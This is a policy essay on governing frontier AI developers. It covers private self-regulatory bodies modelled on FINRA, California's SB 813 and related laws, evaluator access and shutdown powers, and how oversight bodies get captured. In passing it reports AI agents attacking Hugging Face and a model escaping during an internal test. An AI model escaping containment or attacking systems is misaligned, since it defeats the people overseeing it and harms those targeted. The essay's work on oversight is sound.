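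The gap is widest at the last link, because the developer built the model and keeps the logs. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The credits paid for a model from the same family that took part in the attack. METR may have had no better option, but it relied on the company it was investigating for both its budget and its main tool.

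Small failures add up along the chain. Suppose the developer, the auditor, the private body and the agency each pass on a serious problem with probability 0.9. The agency then hears of it with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and the legislature with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the developer's employees can also warn the agency directly, and this works half the time, the agency's chance rises to 1 − 0.27 × 0.5, or about 86%. (These numbers are invented, but they show why a second route is worth having even if it is unreliable.)

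Delegation can still be the better choice when the right strictness for a rule depends on facts that the private body knows and the agency doesn't. Let σ be the standard deviation of the agency's uncertainty about the right answer, and suppose the body always picks a rule *b* points more lenient than the agency would want. If the agency's loss from a mistake is the square of the mistake's size, it expects to lose σ² by deciding alone and *b*² by delegating, so it should delegate when *b* < σ. On a strictness scale from 0 to 10, with σ = 2, the agency expects to lose 4 by deciding alone, 1 by delegating to a body with a bias of 1, and 9 by delegating to a body with a bias of 3.

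The agency can often do better than either by limiting the body's choices, as the economist Bengt Holmström showed in work on delegation begun in the 1970s. It might set a minimum strictness and let the body choose any level above that. But the agency needs some experts of its own to know where to set the minimum.

### One self-regulatory organization under a regulator

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the model for both Hassabis's plan and the Standards Authority. Its power comes from an American law that requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association. For most firms, FINRA is the only one, so a firm that it expels has to close or find another business. Members fund FINRA through fees, and it receives no tax money.

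Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large firms. The largest firms therefore can't take every industry seat.

FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves it only if it is consistent with the securities laws. This can take up to 240 days. Some rules, including those that set fees, take effect when filed, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

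A firm accused of misconduct goes before a FINRA hearing panel, which usually has one professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC reviews the case afresh and can cancel or reduce a penalty, but not increase it.

An AI version would run into two difficulties. Eight months is too long to wait for a rule about a newly discovered danger, so urgent rules would have to take effect at once and lapse unless the regulator confirmed them. And FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while a frontier AI body might have six or seven. FINRA can expel a small broker without much effect on its budget, but an AI body that expelled OpenAI might lose a fifth of its income. (FINRA's own independence from the firms it oversees is also open to question.)

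### The constitutional limit on private enforcement

SEC supervision also helps keep FINRA constitutional. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for everyone else. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a new coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a public commission decided. Under these rulings, a private body may help govern its industry as long as it remains subordinate to a public authority.

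*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested how closely the public authority must supervise. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine, a Utah brokerage, had misused customers' money, and it ordered the firm to stop. FINRA later accused Alpine of disobeying the order and began a fast-track case to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business in the meantime.

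In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win its argument that this gave a private body too much power. FINRA could continue its hearing, but it couldn't expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine had missed its chance to ask for a review. The ruling was preliminary and didn't settle whether the rest of FINRA's structure is constitutional, though one of the three judges would have gone further against FINRA. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left the ruling in place.

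Later that month, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, partly because the private company that helps run it only does calculations for a federal agency, which makes the decisions. The Court then threw out an appeals court ruling against the enforcement powers of a private horse-racing authority and told the appeals court to reconsider. This left the exact limit on private enforcement unsettled.

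These cases matter for any plan that makes a test compulsory. If the law forbids a developer to release a model until a private body passes it, a refusal stops the release immediately, much as expulsion would have stopped Alpine. A court might well want a public official to review the refusal first, or at least within days. The safest arrangement seems to be one in which the private body tests and recommends, and a public agency gives the order. (The ban on delegating federal power doesn't apply to the states in the same way, but state constitutions have limits of their own.)

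### A market of licensed overseers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose having several private regulators instead of one. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve them. Each AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

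This could work well for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for the government to compare regulators, but catastrophes are too rare for that comparison. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and another's have a 1-in-100,000 chance. After three years, the first regulator has a 99.7% chance (0.999³) of a clean record, and the second has a 99.997% chance. The government would have almost no way to tell from outcomes that the first regulator's clients were a hundred times as dangerous. It would have to judge the regulators by near misses and by their methods, which requires the expertise it hoped they would supply. Competition also lets developers shop for the most lenient regulator.

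In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that government authorize private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The government would not have to order developers to take part, and a developer that disliked the terms could stay out and remain exposed to those lawsuits. But the protection is worth more to a developer the more harm it expects its customers to cause, and the people harmed would lose their claim against the developer.

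### Several centers with separate levers

A third possibility is to have no single overseer. In 1961, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues argued that the overlapping, independent authorities in American cities could work better than critics assumed. They called such systems polycentric. In a polycentric system for AI, a court could award damages, an insurer could refuse cover, a government could decline to buy a product, and a safety agency could halt a release, each without permission from the others.

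The United States already has a rough version of oversight by several centers. Export controls led Anthropic to disable two models in June, and in November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. His case doesn't depend on any federal plan, and a company would find it hard to win over every center at once. But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and several centers may demand the same information in different formats. Each may also assume that another is watching a particular risk, so someone needs a specific duty to check problems such as containment during internal tests.

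### What happened to SB 813

A California bill, SB 813, combined several of these ideas. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the bill's unrelated original text in March 2025 with a proposal close to Ball's. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for three years at a time, and they would certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence to the lawsuit, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

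The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) found much to criticize in the bill. It argued that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses that somebody else caused. The attorney general could reject an MRO's plan or revoke its designation, but not modify the plan. Each applicant would audit its own independence, including how far civil society was represented in its work. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become an MRO itself and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue businesses, opposed the bill. The committee still approved it 10 to 0, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records.

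The bill then changed several times before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

| Version | Who recognizes the private overseers | Who chooses the standards | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Each MRO, in its own plan | Certification is a defence |
| Later in 2025 | Attorney general | Each MRO, in its own plan | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person can rebut |
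| January 2026 | A new state commission | Each independent verification organization (IVO), in its own plan | None |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | A seven-member commission | None, but no liability solely for missing a standard |
| September 2026 (law) | Government Operations Agency | Each IVO proposes methods; the agency identifies existing standards | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

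The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers no immunity. Mondaq, in a law-firm summary, interprets the clause on lawsuits as suggesting that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says its exact meaning is unclear. The clause covers only "the fact that an audit has been performed" in accordance with an identified standard. It doesn't require a good result or specify which side the audit helps. A developer could use the audit to show it took care, but if the auditor had warned about the fault that later hurt someone, the injured person would presumably want the jury to hear about the audit too.

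The legislature probably removed the immunity because its Judiciary Committee objected to it. It is harder to explain why the commission was dropped. Its seven members would have been two people from AI businesses of different sizes, an academic, a civil society representative, a worker representative, the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Chamber also objected that the bill didn't say whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rule-making procedure, with public comment and judicial review. The privacy committee suggested more staff and working groups in response, but the commission had been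 removed from the bill by September.

Of all these versions, that commission came closest to a multi-stakeholder body, and the businesses would have had only two of its seven votes. The law replaces it with a state agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society groups appear only on a list of parties the agency consults "as appropriate".

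The law also doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. A developer may pay market rates to the IVO that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must report each year on its methods and funding. But the law gives it no right to enter a developer's premises and no power to hold back a model, so what remains of the 2025 bill is mostly a state credential.

### AB 1405 and the executive order

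A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors whether or not they seek the IVO credential. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state before carrying out a "covered" AI audit in California. They may not review their own earlier work or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the faults they found, the remedies and the limits of the audit, and they must keep these reports for ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks these rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

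A covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test that a developer voluntarily commissions to see whether a model can hack a network seems to fall outside that definition. Some of the most important work on frontier models might therefore need no registration.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September, moved the deadline for the IVO rules from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also brought forward the opening of the auditor registry, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date. The order asked experts to consider a "kill switch" but did not create one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). It also asked them to consider placing IVO staff inside frontier companies.

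Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the resulting report, which the state released in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main recommendations are that the state write baseline standards and that independent verification be mandatory throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and consider assigning them to developers rather than letting developers choose. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would protect more people who report directly to the agency.

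This division of work is much better than the 2025 bill's. Public officials would choose the standards and give the orders, while private experts would do the testing. But none of it is law. Bills from the old session can't carry over, and KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) quotes legislative expert Chris Micheli, who expects the new legislature to take up AI regulation in January. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that Newsom plans another order to let agencies prepare before those bills pass. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on 4 January and has promised independent verification and "real shutdown authority".

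### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law would cover developers anywhere in the country. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. The draft would require large frontier developers to have an IVO check every six months that they comply with the law and that their safety measures are adequate. The Commerce Department's AI center would license the IVOs, receive their findings and refer possible violations to the US attorney general.

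The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The sponsors could reintroduce it, but Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that rules as strong as California's would have to overcome a presidential veto, and that Congress doesn't quite have the votes to do so. If a later bill gives the licensing job to the same Commerce Department center, Congress will also have to decide whether the center answers to the White House.

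Illinois may act first. Its legislature has passed SB 315, which would require annual independent audits of large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and by July the governor had indicated he would sign it. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override state rules soon and considers a court challenge the bigger risk to California's plan. A developer might argue that an order not to publish a model restricts speech, or that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce.

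### The powers that oversight needs

An auditor with a licence but no access can only read what the developer publishes. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promises them access to internal models, source code, training data and conversations with its engineers. According to ITPro, each has a different task. METR, for example, will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The access is impressive, but OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the tasks with them. A statutory right of access should cover models that a developer uses only internally, because the July escape happened during an internal test.

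The federal draft would give IVOs timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June is more specific on some points. Under it, the evaluator would see the developer's full risk report and most capable models, and would get reasonable answers to its questions.

Some of an evaluator's findings will be classified or too dangerous to publish, and board members without security clearance can't see the classified ones. The United Kingdom faced this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, Huawei paid for a center in England where security-cleared staff examined its products. An oversight board with members from the government, Huawei and British telecoms operators supervised the center from 2014. The board published an unclassified report each year, and in 2018 it said it could offer only limited assurance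 about the risks from Huawei's equipment. An AI body could work similarly, with a small cleared panel that sees everything and a public verdict that names the developer. The other members would have to trust the panel, so each chamber should probably choose at least one panel member.

The proposals differ considerably on what would be published. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report and could criticize the developer's conduct, as long as it kept trade secrets and security matters confidential. The federal draft provides for public reports that combine findings from many audits, so readers might not learn which developer failed. California's recommendations would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Those findings would help a regulator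 act, but outsiders also need enough information to notice when the regulator fails to act.

Someone must also be able to stop a release. The California report proposes letting officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, withdraw the order once the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

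That standard suits a model already in use, because shutting it down could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on it. A two-week delay before release does much less damage, so a law could allow one on weaker evidence, such as an unexplained test result. Delay is also the only one of these powers that works for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

The evaluators need money that developers can't withdraw. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently depend on tests by developers or by evaluators they select. The clearinghouse would serve much the same purpose as having the state assign an IVO to each developer.

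### Can competitors agree to slow down?

American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce as illegal in most circumstances, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule forbidding its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Developers who agreed among themselves to delay their next models would be making a similar argument.

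Common safety tests are much easier to defend, since they can help buyers and don't by themselves reduce output. But members can still break the law by using them against a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a plastic electrical pipe maker's win against a steel pipe company that had helped pack a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipe. A frontier AI body would invite a lawsuit from open-model developers if, without a good safety reason, it set a test that only closed models could pass.

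Government supervision can protect an industry body from antitrust law. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those rates. In 2015, it refused similar protection to a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by dentists, that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening services out of business. Although the board was a state agency, the state had not actively supervised it.

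A joint slowdown is most likely to be legal if a public authority orders it, or approves it after its own review. Hassabis's body might meet this condition under a regulator with the right powers. The Standards Authority, as its founders currently plan it, would not. The narrow waiver Dario Amodei has requested would address this if Congress passed it, and in the meantime the companies could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. Each developer can also slow down by itself, as long as it doesn't make a deal with the others.

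### Would other countries accept the findings?

Australia's plan for its own regulator, from November 2026, suggests that it doesn't intend to leave the job to the United States. Even so, not every country has to repeat every test. Australia's medicines regulator can use its American counterpart's assessment reports but still decide for itself whether to approve a drug. An AI regulator could do the same with a test of biological weapons assistance, and spend its own budget on the risks that worry Australians most.

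Accepting another country's verdict outright is riskier. Other countries' aviation authorities had relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After a second crash in March 2019, China, the European Union and many others grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator later did its own review before letting it fly again. Part of the problem was that the American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

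A foreign regulator would want to know who chose the evaluator, what the evaluator could see, and whether a politician could change the result. An American body would struggle to answer if the benchmarks were classified, as the June order allows, or if government testers reported informally to the White House. The United States could share classified results with Australia, a close intelligence partner, but it would be less willing to share them with Brazil or India. Those countries would have to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence, run their own tests, or rely on an evaluator that several governments had jointly recognized.

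## How is such a body captured?

An oversight body is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees or those who fund it. This can happen without a bribe or even much bad faith. Governments might recognize an evaluator because it is independent, and it could then become less independent without any change to its charter. One developer could become its main source of income, or its best engineers could start hoping for jobs at the companies they test.

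### Why an industry might want a regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competitors. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new major carriers since it was created in 1938.

Stigler's explanation was that a few companies with a lot at stake can organize more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would earn three developers $100 million each and cost 100 million customers $5 each. The customers would lose $500 million in total, while the developers would gain $300 million. But a customer would probably spend more than $5 worth of time learning about the rule, whereas a developer could spend $10 million on lobbyists and still gain $90 million if the rule passed. *Law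 Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely in fields like AI, where the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

Later scholars widened the idea to include rules that are too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes influence alone, since regulators need some of what companies know, and bad policies that officials came up with themselves.

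In January and February 2024, the team held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society about how the AI industry influences AI policy, mainly in the United States. Agenda setting came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed rules that affect competition. One of them said developers weren't seeking barriers to competition because their products weren't yet commercially successful.

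That reason has become less convincing. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, as telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they have a duopoly in market share and revenue growth. The interviews are also limited because the team contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, and because counting how often experts mention a tactic doesn't measure how well it works.

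The definition of capture is hard to apply to a body whose members disagree about values. Interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and someone whose goal loses a vote can always say that the outcome went against the public interest. A campaigner who wanted tests for discrimination and an investor who wanted fewer tests could both say that the same code was a product of capture. Members can more easily agree on whether a particular route to capture is open, such as whether a developer can dismiss its own auditor.

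### Funding

FINRA gets most of its revenue from the firms it regulates. Its operating revenue in 2024 was $1.62 billion, of which $958.8 million was regulatory revenue from member firms, according to the Tech Trenches newsletter article *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*. The article also cites Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering, and called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. The SEC may have handled some of the serious cases itself, but 18 is still a small number for a period that includes a financial crisis.

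FINRA's main protection against capture is its majority of public governors. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which these governors acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's attention moves away from the public. For example, a retired official might start consulting for investment firms. Industry members can also chair the board. FINRA (2026) identifies its chairman as the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial and quotes him describing himself as "a firm believer in the self-regulatory organization model".

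FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA now examines certain firms every six years instead of every four, and that it asked two outsiders with industry ties to review its enforcement. Fewer examinations may be sensible for some firms, so this isn't proof of capture. But a captured regulator might make the same changes for worse reasons, and outside observers would find it hard to tell the difference.

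There is better evidence on credit ratings. Bond rating agencies used to charge investors who subscribed to their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

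This suggests that the source of the money affected the ratings even though both agencies had reputations to protect. The consequences were much worse in the 2008 crisis. An official inquiry found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Issuer payment was only part of the reason. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

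### The Gujarat trial

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could cause serious pollution must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state pollution board. The plants used to choose and pay their auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

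The other plants kept the old system. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the trial made four changes over two years:

- It assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- It paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- It sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, it paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

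Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the main air pollutant. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditor tended to report more honestly under the new terms, so the trial didn't work simply by finding more honest people. The treated plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

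The trial is the best evidence that an overseer can fix a corrupted audit market without replacing the auditors. But because it made several changes at once, it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The pollution board could also impose serious penalties, and without that threat, honest reports might have changed little.

The analogy with frontier AI is weakest on measurement. One engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, and another can check the reading the same day. But two competent teams testing whether a model deceives its users may get different answers without either being dishonest, and paying them to agree could lead both to use the same inadequate test. Random assignment also requires many auditors to choose from. Gujarat had them, but only a handful of organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those specialize.

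Even so, each company under the White House accord hires its own auditor, so the auditors work on much the same terms as those who reported 7% in Gujarat. AI auditors may well be more honest, but the accord doesn't require anyone to check by repeating their work.

### Shopping among verifiers

A developer that can choose its verifier may also be able to try another one after a refusal. Suppose each of five verifiers would independently pass an unsafe model with probability 0.1. All five would refuse it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so a developer free to try them all would get a pass with probability of about 0.41, even though no verifier had lowered its standards.

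The effect on the certificate depends on how many models are unsafe. The table assumes that 1 model in 10 is unsafe and that each verifier passes a safe model with probability 0.9.

| Rule | Chance an unsafe model passes | Chance a safe model passes | Share of certified models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assigned verifier | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.2% |
| Any one of five, developer's choice | 0.41 | almost 1 | 4.4% |
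| At least three of five | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.1% |

Requiring three passes out of five is the safest of these rules, but it means paying for five evaluations and finding five qualified evaluators. How much safer it is also depends on how independent the evaluations are. If all five use the same benchmark and it misses a flaw, they are little better than one evaluation.

Real developers would shop more efficiently than this. If four verifiers each pass unsafe models 5% of the time and a fifth passes them 50% of the time, a developer that knows this will go straight to the fifth. Random assignment would cut an unsafe model's chance of passing from 50% to 14%, the average across the five. The other verifiers may also see business going to the fifth and become more lenient.

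Bond issuers have shopped for ratings in a similar way. They could show a planned mortgage security to several agencies, see the preliminary ratings and pay only the agency they liked best. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the three largest agencies to charge for preliminary reviews and to disclose the securities that issuers had shown them. An AI oversight body could keep a register of every evaluation a developer begins, including those the developer abandons, and allow second opinions only through an appeal.

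Reducing the number of verifiers would also limit shopping, but it would cause other problems, such as delays. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares a shortage of AI assessors to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, review the assessor market each year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. If a public body assigns the work, there can be many verifiers without much shopping.

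### Appointments, later jobs and a shared outlook

People who control an overseer's appointments, or who might offer its staff a job, can influence it without giving it orders. In a 2018 working paper, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them.

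The temptation could be much larger for an AI evaluator, because developers pay far more than a government or nonprofit can. Wei and colleagues also report that large developers have hired lobbyists who had worked on important AI policies as congressional staff. Moves between developers and evaluators can still be useful, in either direction. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which logs to ask for, and an evaluator who hopes to impress a future employer may be more thorough.

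A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have tested would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter some of the few people who can do the job. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends making evaluation a profession with stable careers and conflict rules, so that it isn't just a step toward a job at a frontier company. This seems more promising than a long waiting period, though it would take years.

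Evaluators can also come to share the industry's outlook without wanting anything from it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they consider part of their own group, know socially or admire. A former OpenAI engineer who tests OpenAI's models may find the company's explanations reasonable because she would have given the same ones. A conflict-of-interest form won't reveal this shared outlook. Wei and colleagues recommend more research on the problem but suggest no specific remedy.

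### Information, agendas and the stamina to attend

Companies can also steer an overseer by swamping it with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

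So companies don't seem to capture regulators through written comments alone. But they have other ways to reach officials, such as meetings. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of the AI meetings senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

Outsiders can supply citations more easily than test results, which require access to the model. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes weighting each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to a model's internals counts as one hour, while an hour through its public interface counts as 0.2. A developer that advertised 1,000 hours of outside testing through the public interface would get credit for at most 200. The weights are placeholders, but publishing the weighted total would make it harder to present shallow testing as thorough.

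A company can gain more by controlling which questions an oversight body considers than by influencing its answers, since it doesn't need to win a vote on a question that is never raised. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June, before the White House began reviewing its own plan. Companies had therefore written much of what officials had to choose from. This isn't necessarily capture, since Google's framework used the FINRA structure, which Thomas had proposed in April.

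Companies can also influence oversight by lobbying for the regulator they prefer. In 2022, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress to put a small commodities regulator in charge of digital assets. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that he wanted this agency because it was short of money, unlike the SEC. The column also questions OpenAI's preference for the Commerce Department's AI center, because nearly every AI company belongs to a standards consortium run by the center's parent agency.

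A member with good ideas still has to attend the meetings where the others settle the wording. Suppose a body has four working groups that each meet every two weeks, and each meeting takes a day including preparation. Attending them all would take 104 days a year. A developer can assign a different employee to each group, but a small charity would have to commit nearly half of one person's working year, and that person would have to be an expert on all four subjects.

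European AI standards work shows how capture can affect membership. Companies that follow an approved European standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. A joint committee of two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 committee members, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. National standards bodies hold the formal votes, so these figures don't measure who decides. But a delegate who spends two years drafting the text may be able to shape it without a vote.

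One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected some companies of deliberately delaying AI standards bodies. The European committee did miss its original 2025 deadline, but a large committee with a hard job could easily do that without anyone delaying it on purpose.

Unequal access was also an issue in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that AI developers had separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and online votes for the questions they wanted answered. Developers would have to follow the Code, which was a decent reason to meet them separately. But nobody held equivalent workshops for people likely to suffer from discrimination, a risk that was moved to the optional list during the drafting.

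This is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence, because the chairs might have made the same change anyway. Meta's refusal to sign shows that companies didn't get everything they wanted.

### Capture by governments, donors and single-issue groups

Security agencies can use these routes as well as developers. An agency that supplies threat intelligence, grants clearances and classifies results can decide what an oversight body sees and what it may disclose. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the body could become an "intelligence-community subsidiary" outside the rules that normally bind intelligence agencies. It might then test only for cyberweapons, even if it does that very well.

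Governments can also capture such a body by controlling who runs it. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, senior officials fired a new head of the Commerce Department's AI center within days of his arrival. The essay also says that even the administration did not know what a developer had to do to get a release approved. Its author used to work at the White House and says he isn't speaking for OpenAI. Companies have a strong reason to please officials when nobody has written down the rules.

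The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". On a shared board, that threat could lead industry members to vote as the government wants. Putting the two groups in separate chambers would do little to prevent this if one chamber could punish the members of another.

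Donors raise a similar problem for civil society and independent experts. In remarks quoted by Townhall, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, is independent, because it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Donors and investors do overlap in this small field, where two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are among the largest donors to AI safety work. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free computing credits. Shared social ties are a reason to check METR's work, but Sacks doesn't cite any finding that METR softened. He also opposes the approval process that would give evaluators more power.

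A single-issue group can capture a body by caring more about one decision than everyone else does. It might trade its votes on other matters for the one it wants, or use every procedure to delay a technology it doesn't want built. Its motives may be sincere. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supplied the moral argument, and bootleggers benefited because they faced no legal competition that day.

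Yandle's coalition is also an incompletely theorized agreement. In AI, a campaigner who fears bioweapons and a company that sells closed models could both support strict limits on open weights. A body that never asks its members for their reasons may not notice that one of them is a bootlegger. It should at least ask who would profit from a rule.

### Would the Standards Authority shut out smaller developers?

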